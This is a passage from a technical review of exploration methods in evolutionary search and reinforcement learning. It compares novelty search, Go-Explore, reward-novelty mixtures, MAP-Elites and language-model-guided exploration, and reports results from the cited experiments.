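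How quickly the search spreads depends on how much a network's behaviour changes when it mutates. Doncieux and colleagues measured this in the hard maze and in a task where a robot arm pushes a ball. They made 5,000 mutated copies of each network and counted how many squares of a 50-by-50 grid the copies reached. Under novelty search, this number rose and stayed high, even after the population had reached the limits of the space. Networks whose offspring behave as they do soon lose their novelty, so the search favours networks whose offspring behave differently.

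That helps the search spread, but it doesn't guarantee that the search can keep moving. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) introduces the term *dissimila* for points in the search space from which mutation produces little variety. The paper suggests that these may hold back novelty search much as local optima hold back a search for reward. Lehman and Stanley had called novelty search immune to local optima because it ignores the objective, but if this suggestion is correct, the search can still get stuck at dissimila.

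### An archive that is too small

When a full archive drops an old behaviour, that behaviour counts as new again once the population has moved elsewhere. The search may then explore it again, which researchers call *cycling*.

Salehi and colleagues looked for cycling in a search that used a simulated four-legged robot walking through a large maze. They described each attempt with 32 numbers, the coordinates of 16 positions along its route. During the run, they repeatedly calculated how novel earlier populations would be if they appeared again. With archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries, the novelty of old behaviours fell at first but then rose, in one case above its original level. Larger archives reduced the problem.

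Salehi and colleagues showed that a search can return to behaviours it has already explored, but not that this keeps it from finding a solution. Every version they tested found one within the first hundred generations, though they ran each version only three times and also rewarded the robot for reaching three areas of the maze. They found no cycling in the simpler maze, where two numbers described each behaviour and the archive held up to 10,000 entries.

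A small archive may also be unable to correct a misleading measure of distance. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) studies a toy problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. Two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line, but an agent moving along the spiral has to make a whole turn to get from one to the other. Straight-line distance can be misleading in the same way in a maze, when two corridors are separated by a wall.

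Without an archive, novelty search based on straight-line distance stayed near the outer edge of the spiral, because behaviours near the centre received lower scores. It covered the whole spiral only when Salehi and colleagues measured distance along the curve and also used mutations that didn't favour either direction. In real tasks, researchers usually don't know how to define such a distance or design such mutations.

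A large archive solved the problem without these corrections. The search first moved outwards, filling the archive with behaviours near the edge. The centre then became more novel, so the search turned back. It kept swinging between the edge and the centre, in smaller and smaller movements, until it had covered the spiral. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to bring it all the way back, and it succeeded consistently only with more than 1,000.

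This complicates Lehman and Stanley's account, in which the archive is useful because it prevents backtracking. The archive does discourage an immediate return to the same place, but Salehi and colleagues argue that its longer-term benefit is that it sends the search back to neglected areas. Returning can help because some discoveries depend on rare mutations, which a single visit to the right place may not produce.

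An archive large enough for one task may be far too small for another. Lehman and Stanley's archive worked well with only 250 entries, but their search could stop as soon as one robot reached the goal, whereas the search on the spiral had to cover everything.

### Endless meaningless novelty

An agent can also find endless novelty while staying in one place. The standard example is the *noisy television*, a screen in its environment that shows unpredictable pictures. If the agent earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it will see next, it can keep earning that bonus forever by watching the television.

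Burda and colleagues tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Agents with a bonus for prediction errors took much longer to learn to reach the goal, although some still reached it consistently after enough training. The researchers built this maze specially because they hadn't seen the problem in the games they tested, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

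Random network distillation avoids much of this trouble, but a television with a huge number of very different pictures might still look unfamiliar for a long time. Counting visits has the same weakness if each picture counts as a separate state. The colourful display in Viteri and colleagues' machine attracted agents that received a count-based bonus for this reason.

Whether a television can distract novelty search depends on how the search describes each robot's behaviour. If it uses only the robot's end position, the images on the screen don't affect the robot's novelty. If the description also included the last image from the robot's camera, two robots that stopped in the same spot in front of the screen could have completely different descriptions, and the search would keep breeding from robots that stop there.

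Go-Explore can have the same problem when its cells are made from shrunken images, as with the flickering torch. If a television covers four blocks of the image and each block can have any of eight shades, one place can produce 8⁴ = 4,096 different cells. Suppose the archive contains all of these cells, each seen once, and 100 ordinary cells, each seen 99 times. Under the basic selection rule, the television cells have a combined weight of about 2,900 and the ordinary cells only 10, so Go-Explore would start more than 99% of its exploration in front of the television.

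Automatic tuning would probably respond to so many cells by making the image coarser, which might hide the television but could also merge important, distinct places into one cell. Cells based only on the room and the agent's position would exclude the television. However, an experimenter must first recognise that something is a distraction, and in an unfamiliar task a flashing screen might be a clue.

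Randomness can also mislead Go-Explore by making a lucky route look reliable, as in the highway example. The agent in that example at least reaches a new place, while the agent in front of the television makes no progress.

### Finding a solution without improving it

Novelty search can also reach the goal without then improving on its first solution. Lehman and Stanley note that it produces an optimised solution only if better performance also counts as novel. Better performance was often novel in their walking task, but a robot that reached the same place using less energy would not have received a higher novelty score unless its route also differed.

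In *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about practical applications, where solutions with similar or identical behaviour descriptions can differ greatly in performance. Adding performance to the description would distinguish them, but the search would then favour unusually bad results as much as unusually good ones.

High precision also takes many attempts. If Lehman and Stanley had required their maze robots to stop within 2.5 units of the goal instead of five, the target would have had a quarter of the area, so a search that covered the maze evenly would have needed four times as many attempts. If six numbers described the behaviour, halving the tolerance for each would multiply the attempts by 64. Once a search is near the target, rewarding it for getting closer works much better, as long as nothing blocks the way.

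Go-Explore has less trouble with precision because its replacement rule and robustification use the task's reward. Researchers have also added reward to novelty search. This improves precision but can bring back some of the deception the method was meant to avoid.

### A checklist for a new problem

An experimenter who is considering novelty search or Go-Explore for a new task can check the following:

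- **Easy novelty:** Run some random policies and count the different behaviours or cells they produce. If the number keeps rising steadily while the agent learns nothing useful, look for open space or noise.
- **Merged behaviours:** Compare attempts that have the same description. If one looks like a step towards the goal and another looks like a dead end, the description is missing something.
- **Irrelevant features:** Leave out anything that can vary freely without affecting success.
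- **Effect of mutations:** For novelty search, mutate a few networks and check that their behaviour changes enough to count as new.
- **Size of the goal:** Estimate the fraction p of reachable behaviours that would count as success. If the budget doesn't allow for well over 1/p attempts, novelty alone will probably not be enough.
- **Forgetting:** Score some old behaviours again later in the run. If they have become novel again, try a larger archive.
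- **Precision:** If the first success is unlikely to be good enough, plan a second stage that trains on the reward.

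## How much reward should be added back to the search for novelty?

Most later methods bring the task's reward back in some form to improve on the solutions that novelty search finds. The more the reward influences which behaviours survive, the more harm it can do if it is deceptive.

### A minimum standard

The mildest way to use reward is as a pass mark. In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), Lehman and Stanley observe that every successful organism must survive and reproduce, but can do so in countless ways. Their *minimal criteria novelty search* gives a behaviour its usual novelty score if it passes a fixed test, and zero if it fails. In the open maze, for example, a robot could fail by going outside the walls. Passing by a wide margin earns nothing extra. In two maze experiments, this method found solutions more consistently than ordinary novelty search or fitness-based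 search.

The method has trouble getting started if no candidate passes, because they all score zero and selection is random. If one random network in 1,000 can pass, a population of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none that do. The experimenter can first breed a network that passes by some other method, or begin with an easy test and make it stricter. A badly chosen test can also be deceptive. For example, requiring robots to finish closer to the goal than they started could reject those that follow only the first part of the right route through the hard maze.

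*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) evolves mazes together with the agents that have to solve them. An agent may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one agent solves it. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful routes without using an archive or a behaviour description. But the experimenter doesn't decide which mazes appear, so the method is better suited to open-ended invention than to a particular task.

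### Weighing novelty against reward

A more direct approach is to add the two scores together:

S = wR + (1 − w)N

Here R is the reward and N is the novelty score, both scaled between 0 and 1, and w is the weight on reward. Suppose robot A has stopped in a crowded dead end near the goal, with R = 0.9 and N = 0.1. Robot B is one of the first to enter the correct corridor but is farther from the goal, with R = 0.3 and N = 0.8.

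| Weight on reward (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | A |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | A |

The ranking switches at a weight of about 0.54, which the experimenter can't know in advance. The right weight also changes during the search. Once other robots have entered the corridor, B's novelty might fall to 0.4. With w = 0.5, B scores only 0.35, and the search favors the dead end again unless another robot has got further down the corridor.

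Two-objective selection, which Mouret used in the maze, needs no weight. It keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both scores, a set known as the *Pareto front*. A and B both stay, because A has the higher reward and B has the higher novelty. The method would remove a third robot with R = 0.2 and N = 0.5, because B beats it on both scores.

This worked well in Mouret's maze, but it can explore badly when rewards are sparse. In *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters*, Paolo, Coninx and colleagues (2021) tested NSGA-II, a standard algorithm of this kind, on four simulated robot tasks. Only two or three small areas in each task gave a reward. NSGA-II always found at least one of these areas, but then concentrated on it and seldom got much reward from the harder ones. With a 20-joint robot arm, it covered less of the behaviour space than random sampling did.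 Paolo and colleagues suggest that once a few candidates earn a reward, increasing that reward is an easier way to improve the front than finding something even more novel.

The front can also fill up with candidates that do very well on one objective but are useless on the others. Shahrzad, Fink and Miikkulainen (2018), in *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection*, had this problem when evolving sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. The aim is to sort correctly with as few comparisons and layers as possible. If correctness, number of comparisons and number of layers are separate objectives, a network with a single comparison stays on the front even though it sorts almost nothing.

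Shahrzad and colleagues mixed a little of each objective into the others, so that such networks no longer scored well. They then used the objectives to pick the best 20% of the population, and roughly the more novel half of that group became parents. In tests on lists of 5 to 16 numbers, with ten runs for each length, the full method found the smallest networks. The novelty filter helped at most lengths above 11. Novelty's influence depends on the size of the first group, ranging from none at 10% of the population to being the only criterion at 100%. They report that low and medium settings work well.

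### Competing only with similar behaviours

Both kinds of mixture still compare each candidate's reward with every other candidate's. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that this is a mistake when some kinds of behaviour can earn more than others. For example, a cheetah's body lets it travel faster than an ant, but both move in interesting ways.

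Lehman and Stanley evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures and defined novelty by body shape. Pure novelty search would have been of little use here, because most new bodies can't move. So they selected creatures on two separate objectives, novelty and *local competition*. The local competition score measures how well a creature performs relative to the 15 creatures with the most similar body shapes.

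Suppose a creature with an unusual body travels two metres and its 15 neighbours each travel one, so it beats all of them. A creature with a common body travels ten metres, but seven of its 15 neighbours travel further, so it beats only eight. If all the creatures competed together, the unusual one would lose to every creature with the common body, and the search would discard its design before mutations could improve it. Local competition keeps the design as a possible stepping stone to better ones.

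Within a single run, this method found a greater variety of working bodies than global competition did, but its best creatures were less fit. Because the population has a fixed size, attempts to improve unusual bodies leave fewer attempts for improving the leading one.

### MAP-Elites

Local competition began the family of methods known as *quality-diversity*, which look for many different behaviours, each as good as possible of its kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, which replaces the 15 neighbours with a fixed grid. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as follows:

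1. Choose a measure of performance and a few features of behaviour, and divide each feature into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell.
2. Test some random candidates and keep the best one in each cell.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate a copy of its occupant.
4. Test the copy and find the cell that matches its features.
5. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if it performs better than the occupant.
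6. Go back to step 3.

If the cells are areas of the maze, robots A and B no longer compete. A's reward of 0.9 is compared only with those of other robots in the same dead end, and B keeps its place in the corridor until a robot with a higher reward stops there. A and B are equally likely to become parents, so nobody has to set a weight between reward and novelty.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that took eight pixels as input and had to report whether there was an object on both the left and the right. The grid sorted the networks by the total length of their connections and by how far they divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than novelty search with local competition. Its best network was also better than the best one found by an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for correct answers. Mouret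 and Clune think the task is deceptive, which would explain why selecting only for correct answers did worse.

They also traced the ancestry of the stored networks. Parents and offspring were usually fairly close together on the grid, but lineages often crossed long stretches of it. The best network of one kind had ancestors that were the best of quite different kinds. This is direct evidence that the variety of stored networks supplied stepping stones. But Mouret and Clune called the data preliminary and could not explain why random sampling had filled more cells than novelty search with local competition.

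Mouret notes in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) that filling a whole grid takes many attempts. This is a particular problem when rewards are sparse. Paolo and colleagues ran MAP-Elites with a grid of 50 by 50 cells. If all 2,500 cells are full and 25 of them earn a reward, only one parent in 100 comes from a rewarding cell. MAP-Elites explored about as widely as novelty search on their four tasks, but was slow to improve the rewards it found.

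### Fixed and adaptive mixtures in deep reinforcement learning

All these experiments used fairly small networks or other compact designs. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried novelty on networks with over 160,000 adjustable parameters. They built on *evolution strategies* (ES), a method that makes thousands of slightly altered copies of one network, scores them all, and shifts the original towards the alterations that scored well. In a simplified form, the update is

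θ ← θ + (α / nσ) Σᵢ [wRᵢ + (1 − w)Nᵢ] εᵢ

where θ stands for the network's parameters, εᵢ is the random alteration in copy i, n is the number of copies, σ is the size of the alterations and α is the size of the step. Rᵢ and Nᵢ are the copy's reward and novelty. Conti and colleagues converted both to ranks, so that neither could dominate just because its numbers were larger. They compared four settings of w:

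- **ES:** w = 1, so only reward counts.
- **NS-ES:** w = 0, so only novelty counts.
- **NSR-ES:** w = 0.5 throughout.
- **NSRA-ES:** w starts at 1. It falls by 0.05 whenever 50 generations pass without a new best reward, and rises by 0.05 when there is one.

The first test was to make a simulated humanoid walk, with its final position as the behaviour description. In a second version, Conti and colleagues rewarded the distance it travelled forwards and put a three-sided enclosure in its way, so that walking straight ahead led into a trap. The scores are medians over ten runs, and the two rows use different rewards:

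| | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trap | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |
| Trap | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |

Without the trap, novelty alone produced a walking humanoid that earned about three quarters of the reward that ES did, although novelty does not measure energy use or the force of impacts. With the trap, ES got stuck in every run. Pure novelty search and both mixtures got round the trap, but pure novelty search then spread out in all directions, while the mixtures walked further forwards. The adaptive mixture also walked into the trap at first, and escaped as the weight on novelty grew.

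The comparison with ES doesn't separate the effect of novelty from the effect of having several networks, as Conti and colleagues acknowledge. The three methods that used novelty each trained five networks, which could explore different directions, while ES trained only one. The comparison between pure novelty and the mixtures doesn't have this problem, because they all trained five.

They then ran the four methods on 12 Atari games, five times each. They described behaviour by the contents of the game console's memory at every step, which records everything in the game, whether it matters or not. Pure novelty scored lower than ES on nine games, higher on two and the same on one. These are the median scores on six of them:

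| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250.0 | 2,978.6 | 3,785.4 |
| Seaquest | 960.0 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 | 960.0 |
| Q*Bert | 1,075.0 | 1,234.1 | 1,400.0 | 1,350.0 |
| Alien | 3,283.8 | 1,124.5 | 2,186.2 | 4,846.4 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885.0 | 1,761.9 | 6,723.3 | 7,303.3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strongest evidence for a mixture comes from Frostbite, where the fixed mixture scored about eight times as much as ES and 12 times as much as pure novelty. The fixed mixture beat ES on all five games where ES got stuck early, including Frostbite, though only narrowly on two of them. It did worse than ES on six of the other seven games. The adaptive mixture did better than ES on eight of the 12 games and worse on only two.

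In Seaquest, a submarine shoots fish and must surface for air. ES learned to dive to the bottom and keep shooting until the air ran out, because surfacing means giving up points for a while. Pure novelty search learned to surface in all five runs but was worse at shooting than the fixed mixture. The adaptive mixture got stuck on the same strategy as ES. Training lasted 200 generations, so the weight on novelty could increase only four times and never rose above 0.2. When Conti and colleagues adjusted the weight every ten generations, the adaptive mixture did as well as the fixed one. An experimenter using the adaptive mixture doesn't have to choose a fixed weight, but still has to choose how fast the weight changes.

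On Montezuma's Revenge, the setting of w made no difference because no run found a reward to mix with novelty. Seeking novelty in the console's memory evidently didn't lead to the first key.

### Searching for reward only where it has turned up

Paolo and colleagues avoid a combined score altogether. Their method, SERENE, alternates between pure novelty search and small local searches for reward, called *emitters*. It works as follows:

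1. Run novelty search for a fixed number of attempts, and set aside any policy that earns a reward.
2. Start an emitter from each of the most novel of these policies. An emitter is a small evolutionary search that selects only for reward and begins with slightly altered copies of the policy.
3. Run each emitter for a few generations, and drop it if the average reward doesn't rise.
4. Continue with emitters that are improving quickly or exploring unusual behaviours, and stop each one when its reward levels off.
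5. Return to novelty search when the attempts set aside for the emitters run out.

Until it finds a reward, SERENE behaves exactly like novelty search. A reward can't mislead its exploration before or after the first success.

Over 15 runs on each of the four robot tasks, SERENE covered about as much of the behaviour space as novelty search, even though it used part of its budget on emitters. It came close to the maximum reward in the easiest areas within 100,000 attempts, and later reached high rewards in the harder ones. Novelty search alone also earned high rewards on almost every task, but did not maximize them.

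An earlier method, CMA-ME, combined emitters with MAP-Elites and relied on the emitters both to explore and to exploit rewards. It explored less widely than plain MAP-Elites in these tests, which supports keeping exploration and exploitation separate. But the tasks suited SERENE, because the reward rose steadily towards the centre of each rewarding area and emitters had no local optimum to get stuck in. SERENE also has to find each area by novelty alone, so it is no better than novelty search at finding very small ones.

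### Novelty compared with better solutions

*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) combines novelty and local competition in one score, without a weight or a grid. A candidate's score is its average distance to the k nearest candidates that earn more reward than it does. If no other candidate earns more, its score is infinite, so it always survives.

Suppose four robots stop at different points along a corridor, and k = 1:

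| Position | Reward | Nearest robot with a higher reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none | infinite |
| 1 | 3 | at 0 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | at 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | at 2 | 8 |

If there is room for three robots, the search discards the robot at 1 because better robots stopped close by. It keeps the robot at 10, which has the lowest reward but stopped far from any better robot.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared the method with MAP-Elites over ten runs per task. They measured how many cells of a separate grid each method filled, and the total performance of the best solutions in those cells. Their method did significantly better with a two-legged walker and with a four-legged robot among obstacles. The two methods were about equal when the four-legged robot had no obstacles. MAP-Elites has fewer usable cells when part of its fixed grid is out of reach, for instance where an obstacle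 stands, and this can be much of the grid. The new method doesn't set aside space in advance. It also did better in a maze when the description recorded many positions along the route. Both measures favor a broad collection of good solutions, so we can't infer from them which method would reach a single deceptive goal sooner.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, get a similar effect by using thousands of objectives instead of two. Each objective has its own target behaviour, and a candidate's score on it is

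f × exp(−d² / γ²)

where f is the candidate's performance, d is its distance from the target and γ sets how quickly the score fades. At a distance of γ, the candidate gets 37% of its performance as a score, and at 3γ only about 0.01%. A strong candidate therefore can't take over distant parts of the behaviour space, as happened with NSGA-II. The method performed about as well as the leading quality-diversity algorithms, but it needs to calculate how small changes to a solution affect its performance and behaviour, which many simulators don't allow.

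### Choosing a mixture

Novelty alone is enough when success means reaching a particular place, the behaviour description records where the agent got to, and the goal isn't too small. The closed mazes meet all three conditions. Most of the Atari games don't, because a good score depends on aim and timing as well as on reaching new situations. In those games, combining novelty with reward nearly always did better than novelty alone.

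Whether a mixture also beats reward alone depends on how deceptive the reward is, which is hard to recognise before a search gets stuck. A sensible default is therefore to start with reward and add novelty when progress stops, as NSRA-ES does, changing the weighting fast enough to affect the search before the budget runs out. If reward is too rare to guide the start of the search, it makes more sense to explore by novelty first and use emitters after the first success.

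If the budget allows many parallel lines of search, local competition is probably safer than any weighting of reward against novelty, because a misleading reward can then remove only behaviours that resemble a higher-scoring one. Local competition still needs a behaviour description that separates the dead end from the corridor. If both fall into the same cell, the robot in the dead end wins, just as it would in a search for reward alone.

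## Can a learned model decide what counts as new?

Novelty search depends on someone choosing a good behaviour description, and Go-Explore depends on someone choosing good cells. Researchers have tried using trained models to make these choices instead. They began with networks that compress camera images and later used language models, which can also rate how promising a situation looks.

### Descriptions learned from camera images

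An *autoencoder* is a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. The rebuilding error stays low only if those numbers capture whatever varies most between images, so they can serve as a behaviour description that nobody had to design.

*Unsupervised Learning and Exploration of Reachable Outcome Space* (Paolo, Laflaquière and colleagues, 2019) introduced TAXONS, a version of novelty search built on this idea. A camera photographs the scene at the end of each attempt, and the encoder reduces the picture from 12,288 numbers to ten. The search selects for novelty in those ten numbers in about half of the generations, and for *surprise*, the error the autoencoder makes when it rebuilds the picture, in the rest. A large error suggests that the network has seen few similar scenes, much as in random network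 distillation. The autoencoder trains on new pictures throughout the search.

The tasks were a maze, a four-legged robot on an open floor and a robot arm pushing a cube. TAXONS reached more of the possible end positions than random search, but fewer than novelty search that used the true positions.

Paolo, Coninx and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space*, then combined learned descriptions with the emitters of SERENE. The new method, STAX, takes five pictures during each attempt, so its description has 50 numbers. The researchers divided the possible end positions into 2,500 squares and counted how many each method reached in 500,000 attempts:

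| Task | Novelty search with true positions | STAX with learned descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing a ball | 91% | 90.8% |
| Hard maze | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| Arm with 20 joints | 93.3% | 78.2% |

This measure favours novelty search, which explored the same positions that the researchers counted. STAX also used some of its attempts to improve rewards. Even so, it came very close on two of the three tasks.

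The 20-joint arm shows how a learned description can go wrong. Only the position of the arm's tip counted, but the camera images showed the whole arm. The arm can reach the same point in many poses, so much of STAX's search went to new poses. When the images showed only the tip, coverage rose to 86.6%, about the same as SERENE achieved with the true positions. But someone had to know that only the tip mattered, so the designer still partly decided what counted as new by choosing what the images showed.

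STAX also needed to train its autoencoder. With random connections, it covered significantly less in all three tasks and never found a reward in the ball task. But an autoencoder learns what changes the picture, which isn't always what matters for the task. A swinging arm changes hundreds of pixels, while picking up a key may change only a few.

### Go-Explore without cells

*Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* applies the same idea to states. Its method, Latent Go-Explore, has no cells. A network turns each state into a short list of numbers, and the algorithm estimates how crowded the surroundings of each stored state are from the distance to one of its nearest neighbours. This is close to a novelty score for single states. The algorithm then ranks the states from least to most crowded and picks the one with rank R with probability

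P = (1 − p)ᴿ⁻¹ p

In the maze experiment p was 0.05, so the most isolated state had a 5% chance of being chosen and the next one 4.75%. The 14 most isolated states together had about half the total probability. Because only the ranking affects these chances, the estimates of crowding don't have to be accurate as long as they put the states in roughly the right order.

A goal-conditioned policy travels to the chosen state through a series of sub-goals and then explores with random actions. The algorithm takes the sub-goals from the trajectory that first reached the state and drops those very close together. Policy-based Go-Explore instead follows the best known route, which can be a mistake. Near the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the quickest way to the bottom of a ladder is a jump that kills the character, while a longer route is safe.

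Several kinds of network can produce the numbers that describe a state. For a simulated robot arm, Latent Go-Explore used a network that predicts which action was taken between two successive states. This prediction requires little information about things the agent can't influence, so the network's description of a state should mostly leave out a noisy television. For Atari games, Latent Go-Explore used a type of autoencoder.

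In a maze, Latent Go-Explore covered almost all of the reachable space in 100,000 steps, significantly more than Go-Explore with the best cell size found. With the robot arm, Latent Go-Explore explored far more than Go-Explore, which did only slightly better than random actions and never learned to grasp the object. Ecoffet and colleagues had succeeded with Go-Explore on a robot arm, but their cells recorded whether the gripper held the object, while the cells in this test were a plain grid of positions.

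The advantage on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall was slight, and there were only three runs per game. Both methods also found far fewer cells than Go-Explore does with saved states and domain knowledge. The experiments measured only how much the agents explored, with no reward, so they don't show that a learned space leads to higher scores. A state can also be rare in that space without being useful, so the search needs some knowledge of what keys are for to distinguish a new key from a new wallpaper pattern.

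### A language model as the judge

Language models have a lot of such knowledge. Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, kept Go-Explore's archive and gave a language model three jobs that rules and random choice had done before:

1. Read a list of the stored states and select the most promising one.
2. Choose each action after the return, with a reminder of the actions already tried from that state.
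3. Decide whether each new state is "interestingly new" and belongs in the archive.

In the third step for larger tasks, the program instead stored every new state, and the model then removed those that looked outdated, exhausted or too similar to a state with more progress. The agent returned to stored states by restoring the simulator, as in the original Go-Explore.

Lu and colleagues tested Intelligent Go-Explore with versions of GPT-4 from 2024, which are now far behind the best models. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 problems within 150 operations. In BabyAI, an agent that sees only part of a small grid must follow instructions. On the hardest instruction, putting one object next to another, Intelligent Go-Explore succeeded in 84% of runs within 250 steps, compared with 48% for ReAct, a common method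 in which the model reasons before each action.

The remaining tasks were text games. In one, the agent had to find a recipe, gather and prepare the ingredients, and cook a meal. Intelligent Go-Explore succeeded in 92% of runs and ReAct in 56%. In another, the agent had to find a coin in a maze of 40 rooms, and only Intelligent Go-Explore ever found it.

Most of Intelligent Go-Explore's advantage in the coin game probably came from its archive rather than from the model's judgement. The shortest path had 20 steps and an attempt could last only 25, so an agent that started over each time had just five steps to spare. Intelligent Go-Explore could continue from any room it had reached. The 40 rooms had at most four exits each, so a simple program with saved states could have tried every exit in 160 moves. Intelligent Go-Explore had 125 moves and, as Lu and colleagues observed, behaved much like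 such a program.

They also replaced the model's choices one at a time, using random selection of states or actions, or an archive that kept everything:

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, hardest instruction | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Archive keeps everything | 93% | 64% | 64% |
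| All three changes | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| Original Go-Explore, based on visit counts | 38% | 4% | 0% |

The model's choice of actions mattered most in all three tasks. This is unsurprising in the cooking game, where random commands are very unlikely to produce a meal. Choosing the state and filtering the archive also helped, mainly in the two longer tasks. The last row is weak evidence about the original Go-Explore, which normally runs for millions or billions of steps rather than 250.

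Some of the knowledge also came from the instructions. When Lu and colleagues removed hints such as "do not repeat actions if they have no effect", the success rate fell from 84% to 68% in BabyAI and from 92% to 72% in the cooking game. The agent still beat the others, which also ran without these hints.

### Valuing a state for what may lie beyond it

"Promising" is a vague instruction, and a model may interpret it differently each time. GLoW, introduced in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (September 2025), gives the model more to base its choice on. It keeps the five highest-scoring trajectories in full. A language model compares them, picks out important states, and gives each state two values. The *achieved value* is the best score among the kept trajectories that passed through the state. The *potential value* is the model's estimate of what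 the agent could gain by getting past whatever stopped it there.

This follows a standard formula for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs,

V̄(s) + c √(log N / nₛ)

where V̄(s) is the average reward from option s so far, N is the total number of tries, nₛ is the number of tries of s and c sets the weight of the second part. The second part is a bonus for options that the agent has rarely tried. GLoW replaces the bonus with the model's reasoning about obstacles. In the text adventure Zork, for example, several good trajectories end in a cellar where a troll kills the player. Frequent visits would lower the cellar's bonus, but they also suggest that something worth reaching lies behind the troll. The cellar can therefore get a high potential value.

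GLoW returns to the chosen state by replaying the stored actions, then makes three attempts of up to 50 steps each from there. After each attempt, the model compares the outcomes and notes which actions helped. It might note that taking the sword earns no points but makes it possible to survive the troll, which the score alone would not show. The next attempt starts with these notes.

Its developers tested it on ten games from Jericho, a collection of text adventures, with GPT-4.1 mini as the language model. They compared it with other language-model agents, including their own version of Intelligent Go-Explore, and with published results for agents that learn by reinforcement or search a tree of possible moves. The strongest of the reinforcement learning agents, XTX, also returns before exploring, by imitating its best trajectories. MC-DML is a tree search that uses a language model's suggestions.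 These are the average scores on five of the games:

| Game | Intelligent Go-Explore | GLoW | MC-DML | XTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the game | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Zork1 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 48.7 | 103.4 |
| Deephome | 71.3 | 75.0 | 67.0 | 77.7 |
| Ludicorp | 28.3 | 73.7 | 19.7 | 78.8 |
| Enchanter | 50.0 | 61.7 | 20.0 | 52.0 |
| Detective | 316.7 | 310.0 | 346.7 | 312.2 |

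GLoW had the best score of any language-model agent on seven of the ten games and the best score overall on three. It came close to XTX on several games with 1/800 of the steps, but stayed well behind on Zork1. Intelligent Go-Explore did slightly better than GLoW on Detective and Temple.

The number of steps doesn't include what the language model had already learned from text. To check whether it had memorised the games, the developers asked it for directions between places without showing it any play. It answered 11% of the questions about Zork1 correctly and fewer than 20% for every game. It is therefore unlikely to have memorised walkthroughs, but it could still have learned from other text that swords are useful against trolls.

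Removing the analysis of past trajectories from GLoW's choice of state lowered the Zork1 score from 73.0 to 62.0, and removing all of GLoW's additions lowered it to 51.3. These drops suggest that the additions help, but each version had only three runs, and the results varied widely between runs.

### Do language-model agents explore on their own?

These methods tell a language model when to explore. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied what language-model agents do when they are free to explore. They placed agents in simulated households, science laboratories and a crafting game, and gave them no task except to learn as much as possible in up to 100 steps. Their measure, *Exploration Checkpoint Coverage*, is the share of checkpoints an agent discovers from a list prepared for each environment. Checkpoints include places, important objects and things the agent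 can do with them.

Each agent's findings then went to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which had to complete tasks in that environment:

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training a small model to complete tasks made it explore less. It learned to go straight for a goal, and without one it stopped early or repeated itself. Poor exploration could also be worse than none, because incomplete notes misled the model that used them. But not all language models explored poorly, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, found nearly everything on the lists.

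Ye and colleagues then trained small models on both skills, with one exploration attempt for every five task attempts and coverage as the reward for exploring. Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 73.9% with task training alone to 77.2% with mixed training, and to 79.5% when the mixed-trained model could explore before starting. The model trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first. In a comparison of failed attempts, 63% of actions were repeats after task training alone and 25% after mixed training.

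The agents have no archive and never return to an earlier state, so they do only the exploring half of Go-Explore. The coverage reward also means that a designer again has to decide which discoveries go on the list, and an agent gets no credit for finding anything else.

### Searching through game states on ARC-AGI-3

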